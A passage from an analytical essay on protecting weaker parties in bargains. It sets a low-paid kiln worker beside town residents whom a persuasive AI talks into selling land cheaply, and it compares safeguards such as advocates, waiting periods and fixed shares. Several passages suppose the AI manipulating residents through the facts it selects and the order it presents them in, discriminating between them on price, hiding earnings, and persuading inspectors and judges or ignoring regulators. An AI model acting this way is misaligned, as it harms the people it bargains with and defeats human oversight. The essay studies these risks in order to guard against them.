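We might therefore ask what people would want if they knew the relevant facts and thought carefully about them. This corrects the false belief about the water. It may also help Meena, if seeing the kiln's accounts makes her ask for seven rupees. As with any hypothetical consent, somebody has to decide which improvements to people's knowledge and reasoning to imagine, and in a bargain it also matters who supplies those improvements.

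The stronger party often has most of the information. The AI knows what its project will earn and what the land is worth to it, and it can choose which facts to mention. If the residents ask it whether 10 units is a good price, it might answer with a dozen accurate comparisons to towns that got less. Those comparisons would inform the residents without helping them work out how much they could have got.

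The residents also cannot safely let the AI work out what they would want after reflection. Suppose a resident would settle on 15 units if she heard first about a new clinic and then about the loss of the meadow, but on 35 if she heard about the meadow first. Both answers would be sincere and clear-headed. Whoever chooses the order therefore determines her price, and the AI may be the only party able to predict the result of either order. If it reports that her considered price is 15, nobody else can easily show that this is wrong.

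A more cautious rule combines the two standards. The council starts with the recorded 40 units. Information from any source may raise a resident's price, but it lowers the price only if someone with no stake in the project confirms it. If an outside laboratory finds the water safe, the price falls to 28. The AI's months of reassuring conversation do not lower it further.

This rule favours residents and will sometimes block a deal that would have been good for everyone. It helps Meena less. If she hears that her work is worth ten rupees and asks for seven, her new figure counts. But if she studies the accounts and still says that four is plenty, the rule does nothing to raise her figure.

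### A floor and a fixed share

A floor of capabilities can be set without finding out what Meena wants. Suppose adequate food, medicine and savings for old age cost six rupees a day. A minimum wage of six would cover them, even if she would have settled for four. But the owner would then replace her with the five-rupee ox cart.

The state could instead pay every adult two rupees a day whether or not she works. Meena would then have six rupees a day in total, and the owner would have no new reason to buy the cart. She would also be less desperate if he cut her pay. Somebody has to fund the payment, though, and the owner may have enough political influence to avoid contributing.

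A floor set by what people need does little for the town, because nobody there will go hungry without 30 units and the dispute is over how to share a gain. Suppose the project earns 200,000 units a year after costs. At 10 units each, the residents together get a twentieth of that. The floor would not raise their payment, even if the project earned a hundred times as much.

A rule that divided the project's yearly earnings of 200,000 units equally between the AI's owner and the residents would give each resident 100 units, whatever the AI had persuaded her to want. But someone has to measure the earnings, and if the AI pays 190,000 units to another company under the same owner for "computing services", each resident's payment falls to 5 units. Payments based on something an outsider can meter, such as the electricity the project uses, would be harder to reduce this way. Residents must also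 be unable to sell the payments or give them up in advance, or the AI could ask for them back.

At the kiln, an equal split of the ten rupees gives Meena five and the owner five. The cart would also leave him five, so if she got any more, he would have reason to replace her.

### Someone to bargain for them

Unlike an adviser, who explains a deal, an advocate tries to get a better one. A union negotiator who cared about every rupee would know to check the price of ox carts, and could then ask for five rupees on Meena's behalf even if she was content with four. But if he simply does what the carriers tell him, he will ask for four, and if he ignores them, he is another outsider who thinks he knows best. Khader's answer was to work out the aims with the women concerned, which takes time but seems right here.

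The town needs an advocate who can match the AI in negotiation. GPT-5 has already outnegotiated trained business students over property, so the residents would probably want their own AI advocate. The Digital Fairness Act would give consumers clear rights when an AI agent buys things for them, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026). But Anthropic's market suggested that people may not notice when their agent is weak.

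An advocate should also be independent of the other side. The House of Lords allowed a wife's solicitor to act for her husband too, if the solicitor saw no conflict of interest, because a separate solicitor would often add significantly to the cost. That saving may be reasonable in a marriage, but it would be a bad one for the town if the same company had built both AIs, or if the same training had led both to treat 10 units as a sensible price.

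A single advocate is also a tempting target, since the AI might win them over by offering far less than it would need to offer a whole town. The residents could appoint several advocates who report separately, and keep the final vote themselves.

### Time to reconsider

If persuasion fades as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a waiting period could remove much of its effect. EU law already lets people cancel many online purchases within fourteen days, but fourteen days is probably too short, since a good part of the effect in those experiments lasted more than a month.

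The council might therefore require residents to confirm the sale after six months. The AI would have to avoid contact with them until then, since it could otherwise repeat its arguments the day before the vote. People who use it every day would need a different assistant during that time. Even then, the evidence that persuasion fades comes from political opinions, which people also hear about from many other sources. A change in how residents feel about their land might last longer.

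Waiting another six months would make no difference to Meena after thirty years, and she would be much worse off if her pay stopped in the meantime. Trying something new might help her more. If the owner trained her as a moulder for those months at her present wage, she could compare the two jobs, and her choice would then be better evidence of what she wants.

### The right to leave

Meena has had the right to leave the kiln for thirty years. She hasn't used it, partly because she has nowhere to go and partly because she no longer wants to. A right to leave protects people who are unhappy with a deal, so it protects them less as they adapt and become less unhappy.

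The option to walk away can still indirectly help someone who wouldn't use it. When the stronger party has to make everyone the same offer, the people who would walk away keep the offer higher for those who wouldn't. But this works only if the stronger party can't tell the two groups apart, and an AI that has talked at length with each resident probably can. It could offer one woman 5 units and her neighbour 45, and both would sign.

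A rule that everyone in the town must get the same terms would restore the first woman's protection. The proposed Digital Fairness Act is much narrower. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, it would prohibit harmful personalised pricing based on profiling only where the trader knows with reasonable certainty that a consumer is a minor or vulnerable. A cheerful adult who asks for very little might not seem vulnerable.

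What happens if nobody acts also matters. Under the same proposal, people could switch off addictive features of apps. In The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, the Belgian politician Kathleen Van Brempt objects that this puts the responsibility on users when the design is meant to undermine their choice. Her group in the European Parliament wants such features off until the user asks for them. The town could likewise let its agreement lapse every three years unless residents renewed it. A resident who no longer wants to leave would still vote to renew, but the AI would have to face everyone else's questions again.

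An outside body could also review the terms every three years, even if the weaker party was satisfied and no one had complained. It could compare Meena's wage with the kiln's accounts, or the residents' payment with the project's electricity use.

Leaving must also remain possible. After ten years the residents' fields may be under concrete, and the farmers may have forgotten how to farm or moved away. The AI could deposit enough money at the start to pay for restoring the land later. Otherwise the residents' disagreement point gets worse every year they stay, and a right to renegotiate is worth less each time they use it.

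### Rules for a party that nobody can compel

Most of these safeguards depend on an authority that the stronger party has to obey. A labour inspector, for example, can shut a kiln. National authorities enforce Article 5, and anyone affected may complain to them, but fines deter only companies that have money to lose and want to keep doing business in Europe. An AI could ignore its regulators if it were as far ahead of them as Yudkowsky's Superhappies were of the human crew.

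A persuasive AI might not need to defy the enforcers. If it can change what 1,000 residents think, it can presumably persuade a few inspectors and judges, who would then sincerely report that all was well. Bright lines also help here, because an official is much harder to mislead about whether each resident received 40 units than about whether the residents' autonomy is intact.

Some arrangements need less enforcement than others. If the AI promises the residents 40 units a year for twenty years, it can stop paying once it has built what it wanted. If it pays several years ahead, and the town controls the power supply in the meantime, the AI has more to lose by breaking its word. This works only while the AI needs something that the town can withhold. After that, a considerate AI would still follow the safeguards, but an inconsiderate one would have no reason to. People would have to shape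 the AI's aims, or put other checks on it, before then.

| Safeguard | Meena, content with four rupees | Residents whom the AI has talked down to 10 units | Who must make it work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undue influence rules | Little help, since her need explains the wage | Good fit, if someone complains | A court |
| Independent advice | She already understands the wage | Corrects false beliefs, but may leave changed wants | An adviser without ties to the AI |
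| Unconscionability | Helps if four is below the market wage | Unclear, since they may not seem weak | A court |
| EU ban on manipulation | Little help, since nothing distorted her choice | Helps if the harm is significant and the influence unlawful | National authorities |
| Baseline preferences | Keeps her old adaptation | Strong, if someone recorded them in time | Whoever holds the records |
| Informed preferences | Helps if the facts make her want more | Fails if the AI supplies the facts or the reflection | A neutral source of information |
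| Floor of capabilities | Strong, if she keeps her job | Little help, since they are not in need | The state |
| Fixed share of the proceeds | Up to five rupees before the cart is cheaper | Strong, if they cannot sign it away | An auditor |
| Independent advocate | Strong, if he doesn't just ask for four | Depends on his skill and independence | The people he represents |
| Waiting period | None, unless she can try other work | Good against persuasion that fades | Someone who can keep the AI away |
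| Right to leave or renegotiate | Only through less contented colleagues, or automatic reviews | Helps if terms are equal and the land can recover | A court, or the town through what it can withhold |
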